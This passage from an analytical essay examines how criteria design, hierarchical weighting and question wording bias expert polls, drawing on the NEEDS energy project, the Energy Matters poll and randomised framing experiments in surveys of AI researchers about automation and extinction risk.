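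Probability estimates similarly tend to depend on how the questionnaire divides the possibilities into categories, which is called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed this in five studies, both for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. Their explanation is that people start by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little towards what they believe.

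Suppose a poll asks which source will supply most of a country's new electricity in 2050, and respondents start by giving every option an equal chance, then move only 70 per cent of the way to their real beliefs. If they believe renewables have a 40 per cent chance, and the form lists nuclear, fossil and renewable power, they will answer 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 38 per cent. If the form lists nuclear, fossil, solar, wind, hydroelectric and biomass, their answers for the four renewable sources will add up to 0.3 × 4/6 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 48 per cent. The 70 per cent is invented, but any incomplete adjustment would shift the answers in the same direction. Dividing nuclear power into several types of reactor would instead lower the total for renewables.

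Fox and Clemen also found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, though specialists in decision analysis still showed it. This is only partly reassuring for expert polls, because an engineer may know a great deal about today's solar panels but have little basis for judging the market of 2050. The engineer would be most tempted to assign equal shares when making that kind of judgement.

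### Criteria that fit only some options

A technology-specific criterion can also change the ranking by acting as a fixed deduction from one technology's total. NEEDS converted every indicator to a scale on which the worst technology got 0 and the best got 1. Suppose a reactor uses 100 units of uranium per kilowatt-hour, a gas plant 2, and wind and solar power 1 each, because making the equipment uses small amounts of nuclear electricity. The reactor scores 0, the gas plant 0.99, and wind and solar 1, so the criterion lowers the reactor's total relative to the others but barely separates gas, wind and solar.

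In NEEDS, the four indicators most clearly aimed at nuclear power had about 9 per cent of the default weight, so in a weighted sum a reactor that ranked last on all four would lose about 0.09 points out of 1. It would lose 0.11 points if it were the most expensive technology instead of the cheapest.

The ranking method that the project chose made such a deduction harder to win back. According to Schenler and colleagues, when the program compared two technologies, each indicator contributed its weight multiplied by

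(r₁ − r₂) × (10^(−r₁) + 10^(−r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two technologies' scores from 0 to 1. A technology with 0 against a rival's 1 loses 1 × (1 + 0.1) = 1.1 times the weight. A technology with 1 against a rival's 0.5 gains only 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.32), or about 0.21 times the weight. With equal weights, it takes more than five such leads to make up for one score at the bottom. In a weighted sum it would take two.

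Stretching the scale can also produce odd results when the list of options changes. If the organiser drops the reactor from the example, the gas plant becomes the worst user of uranium and falls from 0.99 to 0. A difference that didn't matter now counts as much as the reactor's did. Granat and Makowski (2006), in *Multicriteria methodology for the NEEDS project*, list among the drawbacks of the weighted sum that removing an option with extreme values is likely to reorder the others. Criteria that fit only one option are especially prone to this problem, because that option accounts for almost all of the scale's length.

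Mearns and Sornette went through the NEEDS indicators and marked those they considered biased or redundant. The table gives the main groups.

| Objection | Indicators they marked |
|---|---|
| Applies only to nuclear power | Uranium use, land contamination, radioactive waste, proliferation, potential for a terrorist attack, effects of a terrorist attack |
| Doesn't apply to every technology | Fossil fuel use, large oil spills, independence from imported fuel, and the first four above |
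| Biased against large plants | Financing risk, construction time, deaths in severe accidents, maximum deaths in one accident, perceived accident risk, both terrorism indicators |
| Repeats other indicators | Oil spills, fuel independence, financing risk, construction time, security of supply, conflict, public participation, deaths in severe accidents, both terrorism indicators |

The marking of indicators is uneven. The two terrorism indicators cover any technology's vulnerability and potential damage, so a gas terminal could score badly on them too. Independence from imported fuel also applies to every technology, although solar and wind power do best on it. Mearns and Sornette don't say which indicator each repeated one repeats, so their claim of repetition is hard to check.

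A criterion can be fair even if only one option can fail it. Radioactive waste is a real drawback of nuclear power, and leaving it out would favour nuclear power, just as including four versions of it would bias the list against nuclear power. Fairness depends on whether harms specific to the other options also have their own criteria. Mearns and Sornette say they don't, citing rare-earth mining in China and cobalt mining in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They are partly right. NEEDS had indicators for scarce metals and toxic substances that covered the whole production chain, but neither was specific to one technology's mines in the way that the land-contamination indicator was specific to nuclear accidents.

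### Near-duplicates in the NEEDS list

Reviewers of the 40 draft indicators in Survey II found several that overlapped, and Burgherr and colleagues print their comments unedited. One respondent thought that an energy system's potential to cause conflict and the willingness of citizens' groups to act against it were almost the same, and wanted to keep only one. Another added that the need for public participation in decisions was partly covered by the same question. A third did not see why there was a separate question on running costs, since the average cost of generation already included them. Others wanted to merge fossil fuel and uranium into "non-renewable resources", or to combine private and external costs into a single economic criterion.

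The form asked people to keep or drop each indicator, which made it hard to report that two indicators overlapped. One respondent remarked that some indicators should have been combined instead. This difficulty may be why Burgherr and colleagues found so few indicators that many people wanted to remove, since a respondent who sees two versions of the same question has no reason to reject one rather than the other.

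Mearns and Sornette's final list no longer includes some of the overlapping indicators. It drops citizens' willingness to act and the share of a welfare recipient's budget spent on electricity. A respondent had said the budget indicator partly overlapped with the one for the price of electricity. The list still includes running costs and separate indicators for fossil fuel and uranium.

Some of the remaining overlaps helped nuclear power. Independence from imported fuel, sensitivity to fuel prices and the cost of running an existing plant all favour technologies that need little or no fuel. Solar and wind power benefit from all three. Nuclear power benefits from the last two, because fuel is a small part of its cost. Gas plants do badly on those two, and the average cost of generation had already counted their fuel costs against them.

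Whether two criteria are redundant depends partly on which options the poll compares. Fossil fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions go together for ordinary power stations, so a coal plant loses points on both. But a coal plant that captures its carbon dioxide burns more fuel per unit of electricity than an ordinary one and emits less, so the two criteria measure different things when the poll includes such plants.

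### What a hierarchy does to duplicates

NEEDS multiplied weights down its tree of criteria instead of adding up 36 equal criteria. Granat and Makowski call this hierarchical weighting. In non-hierarchical weighting, respondents weight only the criteria at the bottom of the tree, and a heading's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

Splitting a criterion into several adds less weight in a hierarchy than in a flat list, because duplicates within a branch mostly take weight from one another. If a NEEDS respondent left every button at "average", uranium use got 1/3 (environment) × 1/4 (resources) × 1/2 (energy) × 1/2, or 0.021 of the total weight. If the designers had replaced it with three uranium indicators in the same place, the energy branch would still have had 0.042 to share, now among four indicators, and the three uranium ones would together have had 0.031. In a flat list of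 36 equal criteria, the same change would have raised uranium's weight from 0.028 to 0.079.

The ceiling also limits respondents who really care about one indicator. Pressing the highest button for uranium, worth 16 times the average, raised its weight only from 0.021 to 0.039 if everything else stayed the same. To raise it further, a respondent also had to give more weight to energy, resources or environment, which raised the weight of fossil fuel use or other neighbouring indicators too.

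No shared ceiling limits the combined weight of duplicate criteria in different branches. As the previous section noted, a major nuclear accident could count against nuclear power under land contamination, maximum fatalities, perceived accident risk and the effects of a terrorist attack. These have default weights of about 2.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7 per cent. The first comes under environment, and the others come under three separate groups of risks within society. Together they have nearly 5 per cent of the weight, more than twice that of uranium use. Criteria that rise and fall together can have an influence that none has alone, although Schenler and colleagues say it becomes very difficult for any one criterion to dominate even a moderately large set.

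A hierarchy also replaces one accident of design with another, because a criterion's weight now depends on how many others share its branch. Carbon dioxide emissions got 8.3 per cent by default because they were the only criterion in the climate branch. The social and economic indicators each got a third of the total weight, but there were 16 social indicators and 9 economic ones, so a social indicator had 2.1 per cent on average and an economic one 3.7 per cent. At the extremes, the cost of generation counted 16 times as much as proliferation, although nobody had decided that it should.

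One respondent to Survey II raised this problem with the draft, writing that climate change and waste are forms of damage to ecosystems and that giving them separate branches prejudges their importance. If both had been placed under ecosystems, next to everyday pollution and accidents, the default weight of carbon dioxide would have halved to 4.2 per cent, and that of uranium use would have doubled to 4.2 per cent. Another respondent called the hierarchy manipulative. Burgherr and colleagues answer that complete agreement on the arrangement is impossible and that openness about it is enough. Openness lets readers recalculate the result, but it doesn't help respondents who never see the alternative hierarchy.

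These defaults matter more because many people did not move away from them. Schenler and colleagues report that 37 of the 159 participants gave environment, economy and society equal weight, and that respondents on the whole left uranium, minerals, direct jobs, running costs and terrorism at "average". They may have meant these answers, but the buttons were already set to "average" when the program opened. According to the NEEDS user guide, the first ranking a person saw also came from equal preferences on every criterion.

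In *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) looked for such effects outside the laboratory by analysing 61 environmental and energy cases that used multi-criteria decision analysis. They conclude that hierarchical weighting is likely to distort weights when some branches hold many more criteria than others, because criteria in the larger branches end up with less weight. One strength of this evidence is that the participants cared about the result. It is weaker on causes, because the cases also differed in subject and analysts may well break the most important topics into more criteria.

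### Overlap in the Energy Matters poll

The Energy Matters poll had no tree and added up 12 equally weighted criteria, so every overlap counted in full. The clearest overlap is between its two grid criteria, costs to the grid and benefits to the grid. Coal scored 1.8 and 2.4 on them, and solar panels 8.3 and 7.5 (lower is better). The table shows how the gap between coal and solar panels changes if the two criteria are averaged into one or removed.

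| | Coal | Solar panels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published total (12 criteria) | 53.3 | 70.9 | 17.6 |
| Grid criteria averaged into one | 51.2 | 63.0 | 11.8 |
| No grid criteria | 49.1 | 55.1 | 6.0 |

Two of the 12 criteria supply about two thirds of coal's lead. Mearns and Sornette's text also gives grid scores for nuclear power, solar thermal power and biomass. These three technologies, coal and solar panels keep the same order in all three versions, but the result looks more decisive in some versions than in others. Some gaps also widen. For example, solar panels beat biomass by 2.7 points in the published totals and by 7.9 with a single grid criterion.

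Mearns and Sornette are right that engineering benefits and financial costs are different things, but technologies received similar scores on both. When they plotted one set of scores against the other, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of 0.93 that passed near zero (R² = 0.97), so a technology's cost score could be used to predict its benefit score almost perfectly. Including the second criterion therefore gave the topic much more weight while adding almost no information.

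The weather dependence of solar and wind power also counted under other criteria. Participants were supposed to include the cost of compensating for it in the cost of energy. Mearns and Sornette compare the scores for energy return with published figures that allow for storage, which they say matches how participants scored. They also suggest that the scores for carbon dioxide included emissions from gas plants that back up renewables. If so, five of the 12 criteria counted the same weakness. Including it in any one of them is reasonable, but a poll that counts the cost of backup for solar power under cost of energy does not need to count it again under costs to the grid.

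### Consistency, duplication or a halo?

Mearns and Sornette interpret the high correlations as evidence of the participants' skill. They picked five pairs of criteria that should be correlated and found R² between 0.77 (fatalities and chronic illness) and 0.97. For fatalities and resource availability, which should not be correlated, R² was 0.05. In their view, the participants were consistent and their scores can substitute for unavailable data.

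But consistent scores can still count the same advantage twice, since accurate experts will give similar scores to criteria that really do go together. Granat and Makowski make the general point that weighted sums assume the criteria are independent, and so partly double-count those that aren't.

A halo effect is a different problem, and it would make the scores themselves wrong. It occurs when an overall impression of something influences judgements of its individual features. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version liked his appearance, mannerisms and accent, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. An expert who dislikes wind farms might likewise score them poorly on subsidies, land and bird deaths without considering each in turn.

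The Energy Matters scores don't seem to come from a single halo effect, where overall liking or dislike of a technology determines all its scores. Participants gave coal 9.8 out of 10 for carbon dioxide, close to the worst possible score, but 1.8 for costs to the grid. Wave power had almost the opposite profile. In several cases the scores also correlate with outside figures, with an R² of 0.90 against published costs of electricity and 0.80 against rates of serious illness.

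Smaller halo effects are harder to rule out. A participant who thinks solar power is "unreliable" could mark it down for that reason on the grid, economic and resource criteria while still scoring it well on health. The carbon dioxide scores may reflect such an effect. They match published figures almost exactly for nuclear, hydroelectric, geothermal, gas and coal power, but show little or no relationship to them for wind, solar and biomass. Participants rated solar panels as nearly as carbon-intensive as natural gas. Mearns and Sornette attribute this to emissions from backup plants, but a general dislike of solar power would produce the same error, and the published averages are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

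Mearns and Sornette's method of calculating the correlations may also make them look stronger than they are. Each point on their charts is an average over the participants, which hides individual disagreements. For the grid criteria, the points fall into two distant clumps, one of controllable power stations and one of weather-dependent sources. This gives a high R² even if the scores inside each clump are only loosely related. The paper also tests only six of the 66 possible pairs of its 12 criteria. Correlations for all 66, calculated separately for each participant, would show much better whether some people had scored everything in line with one impression.

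Changing the question order could also help show whether a halo effect caused the correlations between criteria. The poll covered one technology a day, so participants gave all 12 scores while thinking about a single technology, which is the arrangement most likely to produce a halo effect. If a randomly chosen half of the participants had instead scored every technology on one criterion before moving to the next, lower correlations in that half would have suggested a halo effect, while unchanged correlations would have suggested that they came from the facts or from overlap between the criteria.

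### Remedies and their side effects

The most direct remedy is to merge criteria that measure the same thing, which works well when they share a unit. Some respondents to Survey II, for example, suggested adding deaths from normal operation and deaths from accidents into one indicator. Merging works badly when the units differ. NEEDS measured chemical waste in kilograms and radioactive waste in cubic metres, and a respondent asked why. A single "hazardous waste" criterion would apply to every technology and remove a criterion aimed at nuclear power, but analysts would first have to decide how much chemical waste equals a cubic metre of radioactive waste. Respondents would otherwise have made that judgement openly.

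Merging criteria can also hide a difference people care about. A respondent may fear one accident that kills a thousand people more than a thousand accidents that kill one person each, and a count of total deaths can't capture that preference. A high correlation between two criteria is therefore a reason to re-examine them, not to delete one. A useful check is to imagine two options that are equal on the first criterion and ask whether a difference on the second would still matter. For fatalities and chronic illness, it would. For grid costs and grid benefits, it depends on whether the benefits include anything not already counted in the costs.

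**Weighting from the top down.** If respondents divide the weight among the main headings before they see the criteria underneath, the number of criteria under a heading cannot influence that division. NEEDS allowed this but didn't require it. Its user guide described both top-down and bottom-up strategies, and the screen showed all the levels at once. So the tree stopped extra criteria from automatically adding weight to their heading, but a long list of social indicators could still affect how important "society" seemed. As described above, the side effect is that criteria in crowded branches get smaller weights. Asking respondents to check the final weights of the individual criteria, and to correct any that surprise them, would catch the worst cases.

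Asking for weights on both broad themes and individual criteria also gives a simple test of whether themes gain weight by containing more criteria. Lüchinger, Haase and colleagues nearly had the data for this test in *Bridging stakeholder perspectives through deliberation*. In their workshops on storing summer heat for the winter, 25 people from energy companies, engineering firms, government and research weighted 13 criteria in small groups. They ranked cards by importance, added blank cards where the gap between two criteria was large, and said how many times more important the top card was than the bottom one. Before and after the group work, each person also divided 100 points among six broad aspects, such as economic, social and technological ones. These points can't be compared directly with the summed weights of the cards because the six aspects don't match the five themes into which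 the researchers sorted the cards. The aspects differed because the researchers wanted a general framework for the individual questions. Some criteria also belonged to more than one theme, and the researchers assigned each to its dominant one.

Splitting a criterion matters because each option's total is a sum of its scores. Granat and Makowski describe a family of methods in which respondents state, for each criterion, a value they hope for and a value they want to avoid, and the program looks for the option whose least satisfactory criterion is the best. It adds a small multiple of the sum only to break near-ties. Repeating a criterion then has almost no effect, because repeating a number in a list doesn't change the lowest one. In the example at the start of this section, X's lowest score is 4 and Y's is 6, so Y wins with or without the split.

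The drawback is that a single bad score can make an option lose. An organiser who used this method with a criterion that only one technology can fail would give that criterion close to a veto. Granat and Makowski also point out that the method requires more effort from respondents than plain weights do. NEEDS tested nine formulas and several variations, and four team members compared them without knowing which was which. The formula they chose still added up contributions from every indicator, so duplicate indicators in different branches kept their effect. Its extra penalty for bad results increased the effect of criteria aimed at one technology.

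## How far can the wording of a question move an expert's answer?

A poll with a balanced list of criteria can still produce a biased ranking if the wording of its questions favours some options. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by asking a different but logically equivalent question. Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 provide good measurements of framing effects on experts, because the organisers gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the same questions. AI has progressed so fast that the forecasts are now out of date, but the gaps between the answers to each version still show how much the wording mattered.

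### Asking for a date or for a probability

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that 352 researchers answered, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that 2,778 answered. Both teams asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, half of the respondents got a fixed-years form, which asked how likely this was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half got a fixed-probability form, which asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent.

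The two forms should give the same result, since the answers to each are three points on the same curve of probability against time. Respondents were assigned a form at random, so the average curves of the two groups should also match, apart from random error.

In 2023 the fixed-probability group put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, and the fixed-years group put it 34 years away. That 17-year difference is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the combined forecast moved 13 years closer over a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues had already found differences between the forms in every prediction question of the 2016 survey, and in their pilot studies.

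Part of the gap may come from the analysis. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and used it to find when the chance would reach 50 per cent. If a respondent gives chances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent on the fixed-years form, that date comes from extending the curve beyond the last answer. On the fixed-probability form, respondents state the date themselves.

Grace and colleagues combined the forms by giving them equal weight and averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. The average reached 50 per cent in 2047, 24 years after the survey. That is slightly earlier than the midpoint between 17 and 34 years because they averaged probabilities rather than dates. They say they do not know which form is more accurate, so equal weights are reasonable. But using only one form would have given a headline date of about 2040 or 2057, depending on the form. Averaging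 helps most when the truth lies between the two forms' results, which it may not.

The form can also confuse people. A total of 196 respondents in 2023 gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible because an event that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. Others wrote a calendar year, such as 2033, where the form asked for a number of years. The researchers removed the falling probabilities and corrected the calendar years.

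### Leaving room for "never"

People who think an event may never happen can enter a low probability for every year on a fixed-years form, but on a fixed-probability form they have to give a date by which the event is 90 per cent likely to have happened, and they may not have one.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used only the fixed-probability form in their 2012–13 survey, but added a box marked "never". Of 170 respondents, 2 ticked it for the 10 per cent level, 7 for the 50 per cent level and 28 for the 90 per cent level. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, which excluded the most sceptical people and made the averages earlier. They reported a median of 2075 for the 90 per cent level. If all 170 people answered, counting the 28 as later than everyone else would have moved that median to about the 60th percentile of the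 remaining answers. In the 2023 survey, some respondents typed "never" or "infinity", and the researchers counted these as 100 million years.

In a more recent survey, conducted in May 2024 and reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. They used both forms of the question and fitted curves to the answers. People's median forecasts did not differ significantly between the forms.

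The answers on the two forms did differ at high probabilities. The AI researchers' median date for a 90 per cent chance was 2100 on the fixed-probability form, but their median probability for 2100 was only 70 per cent on the fixed-date form. The gap was larger among the public, whose median date for a 90 per cent chance was 2075 but whose median probability for 2100 was only 60 per cent.

The missing "never" option probably explains much of this. Dreksler and colleagues warn that leaving it out of the fixed-probability form may have made the forecast dates too early. They asked separately how likely it was that AI would never have subjective experience, and the researchers' average answer was 29 per cent. Someone who gives "never" a 29 per cent chance cannot be 90 per cent sure that AI will have subjective experience by any date, but the form still required one.

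It is less clear why the forms agreed around the 50 per cent point in this survey but differed by 17 years in the 2023 survey. Respondents may treat the listed dates as a hint about what counts as a long time. The fixed dates in Dreksler and colleagues' survey went up to 2100, 76 years ahead, while those in the 2023 question stopped at 40 years. Neither team varied the dates, so this is only a guess.

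### Every task or every job

The largest gaps in the AI surveys come from asking about occupations instead of tasks. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated this for every occupation. The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reached 50 per cent.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
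|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. The predicted date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but respondents in all three surveys put it decades later.

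Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they don't know what causes it. The two versions differed in more than the noun. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation", or thought about when employers would actually replace people.

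Results from the 2016 survey suggest that the word "every" was not the main cause. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, but to do the job of an AI researcher only after 109 years. Those who had studied in North America gave 74 and 124 years. Both groups contradicted themselves about a single named job, since AI research is made up of tasks. No other listed job had a date nearly as late. AI research was the respondents' own job, and people may be slow to see their own job as replaceable.

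One of the suspected misreadings appears in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a later review for RAND, an American research organisation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the occupations forecast requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the question included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and researchers checked it. If an error like this can survive checking, respondents working through a long questionnaire could easily have made it too.

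The gap of 69 to 104 years combines the effects of the noun, the instruction and the earlier questions, so it is not a pure framing effect. The comparison between fixed years and fixed probabilities isolates framing better, because both forms used the same event and definition.

### Adding a cause, a deadline or an example

Smaller changes in wording can also lead to contradictory answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about whether AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

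| What the question asked about | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing it | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 19.4% | 10% |

Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Yet respondents gave it a probability 3.2 points higher. Chance would not usually produce a difference this large in groups of this size, and the 2022 survey showed a similar difference in the same direction. A likely explanation is that a named cause is easier to imagine than an unspecified one, which may also be how the conjunction fallacy arises.

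The format of the question also mattered. In another question, respondents assumed that machines would one day outperform people at every task, and divided 100 per cent among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the worst outcome 9 per cent on average, well below the answers to the direct questions. The figure should have been at least as high, because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and respondents had already assumed powerful AI. People may pay more attention to a disaster when it appears alone than when it is one of five outcomes. This matters for polls about power technologies, which could ask about a reactor accident in either format.

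Some changes in wording have little or no effect. The researchers also gave some respondents a definition of AI safety research with one extra example, about reducing bias in AI models. Respondents gave nearly identical answers with and without the example when asked how much priority society should give to such research (p = 0.56), although the example might have made the subject seem broader and less speculative.

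### Percentages or "1 in X"

The most dramatic result concerns very small probabilities and came from college graduates, not experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2 per cent. A follow-up survey first gave people examples of unlikely events with their odds, then asked for an answer as odds. Grace and colleagues report that the answers to the two versions differed by a factor of almost a million. A full millionfold drop would turn 2 per cent into 1 in 50 million.

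The institute changed two things at once, so its experiment cannot separate the effect of the odds format from that of the examples. People who have just read about very unlikely events may choose a similarly low number for extinction. But asking for percentages can push estimates too high, because people tend to think in whole numbers and the smallest above zero is 1 per cent. Nobody knows the true probability of extinction, so the experiment cannot show which version came closer to it.

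It is also uncertain how far the result applies to experts. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on the post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among experts, most of whom had already formed views. The employee added that researchers have done very little work on forecasting low probabilities. Grace and colleagues suggest that the effect could apply to AI researchers to some degree. However, they note that those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, which makes a drop to one in millions seem unlikely. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is based on a test of the effect among experts.

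The response scale can favour one option over another when only some options carry a risk of rare disasters. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people, while a coal plant is certain to kill 20 people through pollution. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 for the reactor and 20 for the coal plant. If the form accepts only whole percentages, an expert who wants to record some risk for the reactor has to enter at least 1 per cent. That implies 100 expected deaths and makes the reactor look more dangerous than the coal plant. An expert who enters 0 per cent leaves out the accident altogether. The scale does not affect the estimate for the coal plant, because its deaths are certain.

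When Müller and Bostrom asked how soon machines would go on to greatly surpass people, respondents chose probabilities from a drop-down menu in steps of 1 per cent. The 1 per cent steps did little harm there because most respondents thought the probabilities were well above 1 per cent.

### Figures shown beside the question

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) differs from the earlier AI surveys in several ways. It questions the same 339 experts every month, so a change in the forecasts is less likely to come from a change in who answered. It mostly asks about quantities that someone can later look up, such as the share of American electricity that AI uses, rather than about "every task". For many of these quantities, each expert gives a 25th percentile (a value they think the outcome has a 25 per cent chance of falling below), a median and a 75th percentile.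 Because these questions fix the probabilities and ask for values, the panel does not measure how experts would have answered if given values and asked for probabilities.

Asking the same people the same question every month is a good way to track how opinion changes. If the wording biases the answers by the same amount each time, the bias cancels out when months are compared, but it remains in each month's forecasts.

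Another hazard is that a question may give experts a baseline that is later revised. One question asked the panel what share of working hours in the United States people would do with the help of generative AI by 2030. The form gave the current share as 2 per cent, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version put it at between 1.6 and 6.6 per cent, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1 per cent. The experts' median forecast was 18 per cent, which is nine times the figure they saw but only about four times the revised one.

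How much the old figure affected the forecast depends on how the experts made their estimates. If they multiplied the current share, the corrected figure would have raised their forecast to about 37 per cent, but if they estimated the 2030 level directly, it would have made no difference. The panel showed everyone the same figure, so it is impossible to tell from the data which method they used. In a poll that compares options, a wrong starting figure for one technology would bias only that technology's result.

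### Asking what other people think

Researchers can easily lose track of their own wording. Another question in the panel described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI and asked experts what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030. Murphy and colleagues first summarised the answers as the experts' own probabilities, including a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. They corrected the report after readers pointed out the difference.

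An expert's probability of rapid progress can differ a lot from the share of the panel they expect to call progress rapid. An expert might give rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, and expect 90 per cent of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 15 per cent to say so if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 30 per cent. Asking about the panel made sense because researchers can check the answer in 2030, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. But nobody knows how many respondents answered that question and how many gave their own probability of rapid progress.

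Mearns and Sornette raise the same problem with two NEEDS indicators, citizens' fear of a technology's normal operation and their perception of its accident risk. They warn that people who answer such questions may substitute their own views for the public's. In NEEDS, those people were the social experts who supplied the values by telephone, not the survey respondents. An expert who personally fears nuclear power might well expect Europeans in 2050 to fear it too.

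### How much should a statement spell out?

In a Delphi poll, experts usually respond to short statements about the future, and organisers often treat agreement as a sign of success. But the wording of a statement can create agreement or disagreement by itself. If the statement is "Solar power will be widespread in Europe by 2040", two experts who both expect solar to supply a fifth of the electricity may answer differently because they interpret "widespread" differently. Two others may both agree with the statement even though one expects a tenth and the other a half. With the wording "Solar power will supply at least a third of Europe's electricity by 2040", different answers would reflect different forecasts.

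Müller and Bostrom encountered this problem with a carefully chosen definition. They asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that it was impossible to know what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work. These readings could give very different dates, because a few occupations employ a great many people.

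Grace and her colleagues replaced this wording with "every task" and "better and more cheaply than human workers". They also told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Respondents no longer had to interpret "most" and "typical", but the new standard was much harder to meet. Grace and colleagues point out that looser definitions should produce earlier dates. Müller and Bostrom's median was 2040, about two decades before the 2016 survey's date of 2061. Some of that difference may also reflect who took part, since many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had attended conferences the pair organised.

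Adding detail can cause its own problems. The scenarios in the expert panel's question about rapid progress took up more than three pages, so respondents may have forgotten that the question was about other panelists. Shorter questions can also fail if they ask people to imagine an unfamiliar situation. In 2023, respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made if various inputs, such as funding, had been half as large over the previous decade. Many more people than the researchers expected answered 0 or 100 per cent, which suggests that they had misunderstood the question.

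### Scope, units and names in the power polls

No experiment like those in the AI surveys supports the complaints about wording in the power polls. NEEDS and the Energy Matters poll each showed all their respondents the same wording. The arguments below therefore show how the wording could favour some technologies, but not how much it did.

**Scope.** A question's scope is what people are meant to include when answering it. The NEEDS indicators for "normal operation" covered the whole production chain, despite Mearns and Sornette's objection to the phrase. But the definitions did not make this consistently clear. The question about damage to ecosystems referred to "each complete electricity generation technology chain", while the one about illness referred to a technology's "associated energy chain". Mearns and Sornette took the second phrase to include coal mining but not the mining of cobalt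 and rare-earth elements for renewable technologies. That seems a natural reading for someone without the database report. The analysts had already calculated the values, so such a misreading could only have changed how much weight respondents gave the indicator.

The NEEDS definition of availability is a stronger example. It described the share of time a plant is able to run, and listed equipment failures and maintenance as the causes of lost time. Read literally, it counts a solar panel that never breaks down as available even at night. Mearns and Sornette call the wording biased, though they don't explain why. The adaptability indicator measured how easily a technology could take in technical progress, which rewards technologies with more room to improve. If NEEDS had asked about "maturity" instead, the same facts would have favoured coal and nuclear power.

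The Energy Matters poll also had a problem of scope. Participants were supposed to score each technology for the whole world. According to Mearns and Sornette, though, solar thermal power scored better than solar panels on the two grid criteria (6.2 and 5.6 against 8.3 and 7.5, where lower is better) because solar thermal plants should only be built in deserts, while many solar panels are in cloudier, more seasonal places. Participants therefore judged solar thermal power where it works best and solar panels where people have installed them. Solar thermal plants can also store some heat, which would have improved their scores anyway, so the scores do not show how much the difference in scope contributed.

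**Units.** Mearns and Sornette calculated a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ accident deaths per kilowatt-hour by dividing five deaths by the 316 terawatt-hours that a one-gigawatt reactor would generate in 40 years at 90 per cent of full output. The same rate is 0.016 deaths per terawatt-hour, or about eight deaths a year in a country that gets 500 terawatt-hours a year from such plants.

Changing the unit would not have changed the NEEDS scores, because multiplying every value by a billion leaves each technology in the same position between the worst and the best. But the unit could have affected the weights. A respondent who moved the cursor over a dot and saw a number like 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ might have decided that deaths in accidents hardly mattered, while "eight deaths a year" might have made them seem important. A low weight would have helped whichever technologies have the deadliest accidents. In a poll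 where experts estimate the values themselves, an unfamiliar unit could also cause errors of several orders of magnitude, with the largest errors for the technologies they know least well.

**Names.** The name "nuclear power" may provoke feelings that a list of a plant's costs, emissions and deaths would not. Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" out of a similar concern that existing terms, including "artificial intelligence" and "singularity", might link their questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. They did not test whether the new term changed anyone's answer.

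A poll comparing power sources could test the effect of names by giving half of the experts the names and the other half neutral descriptions, but a gap between the groups would be hard to interpret. An expert who sees the name "nuclear power" can use knowledge that the description leaves out, such as how often reactors have gone over budget, so a lower score for the named option might come from prejudice or from better information. To find out which, an organiser could ask the experts who saw the name for their reasons and add any relevant facts to the description.

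### When wording changes the ranking

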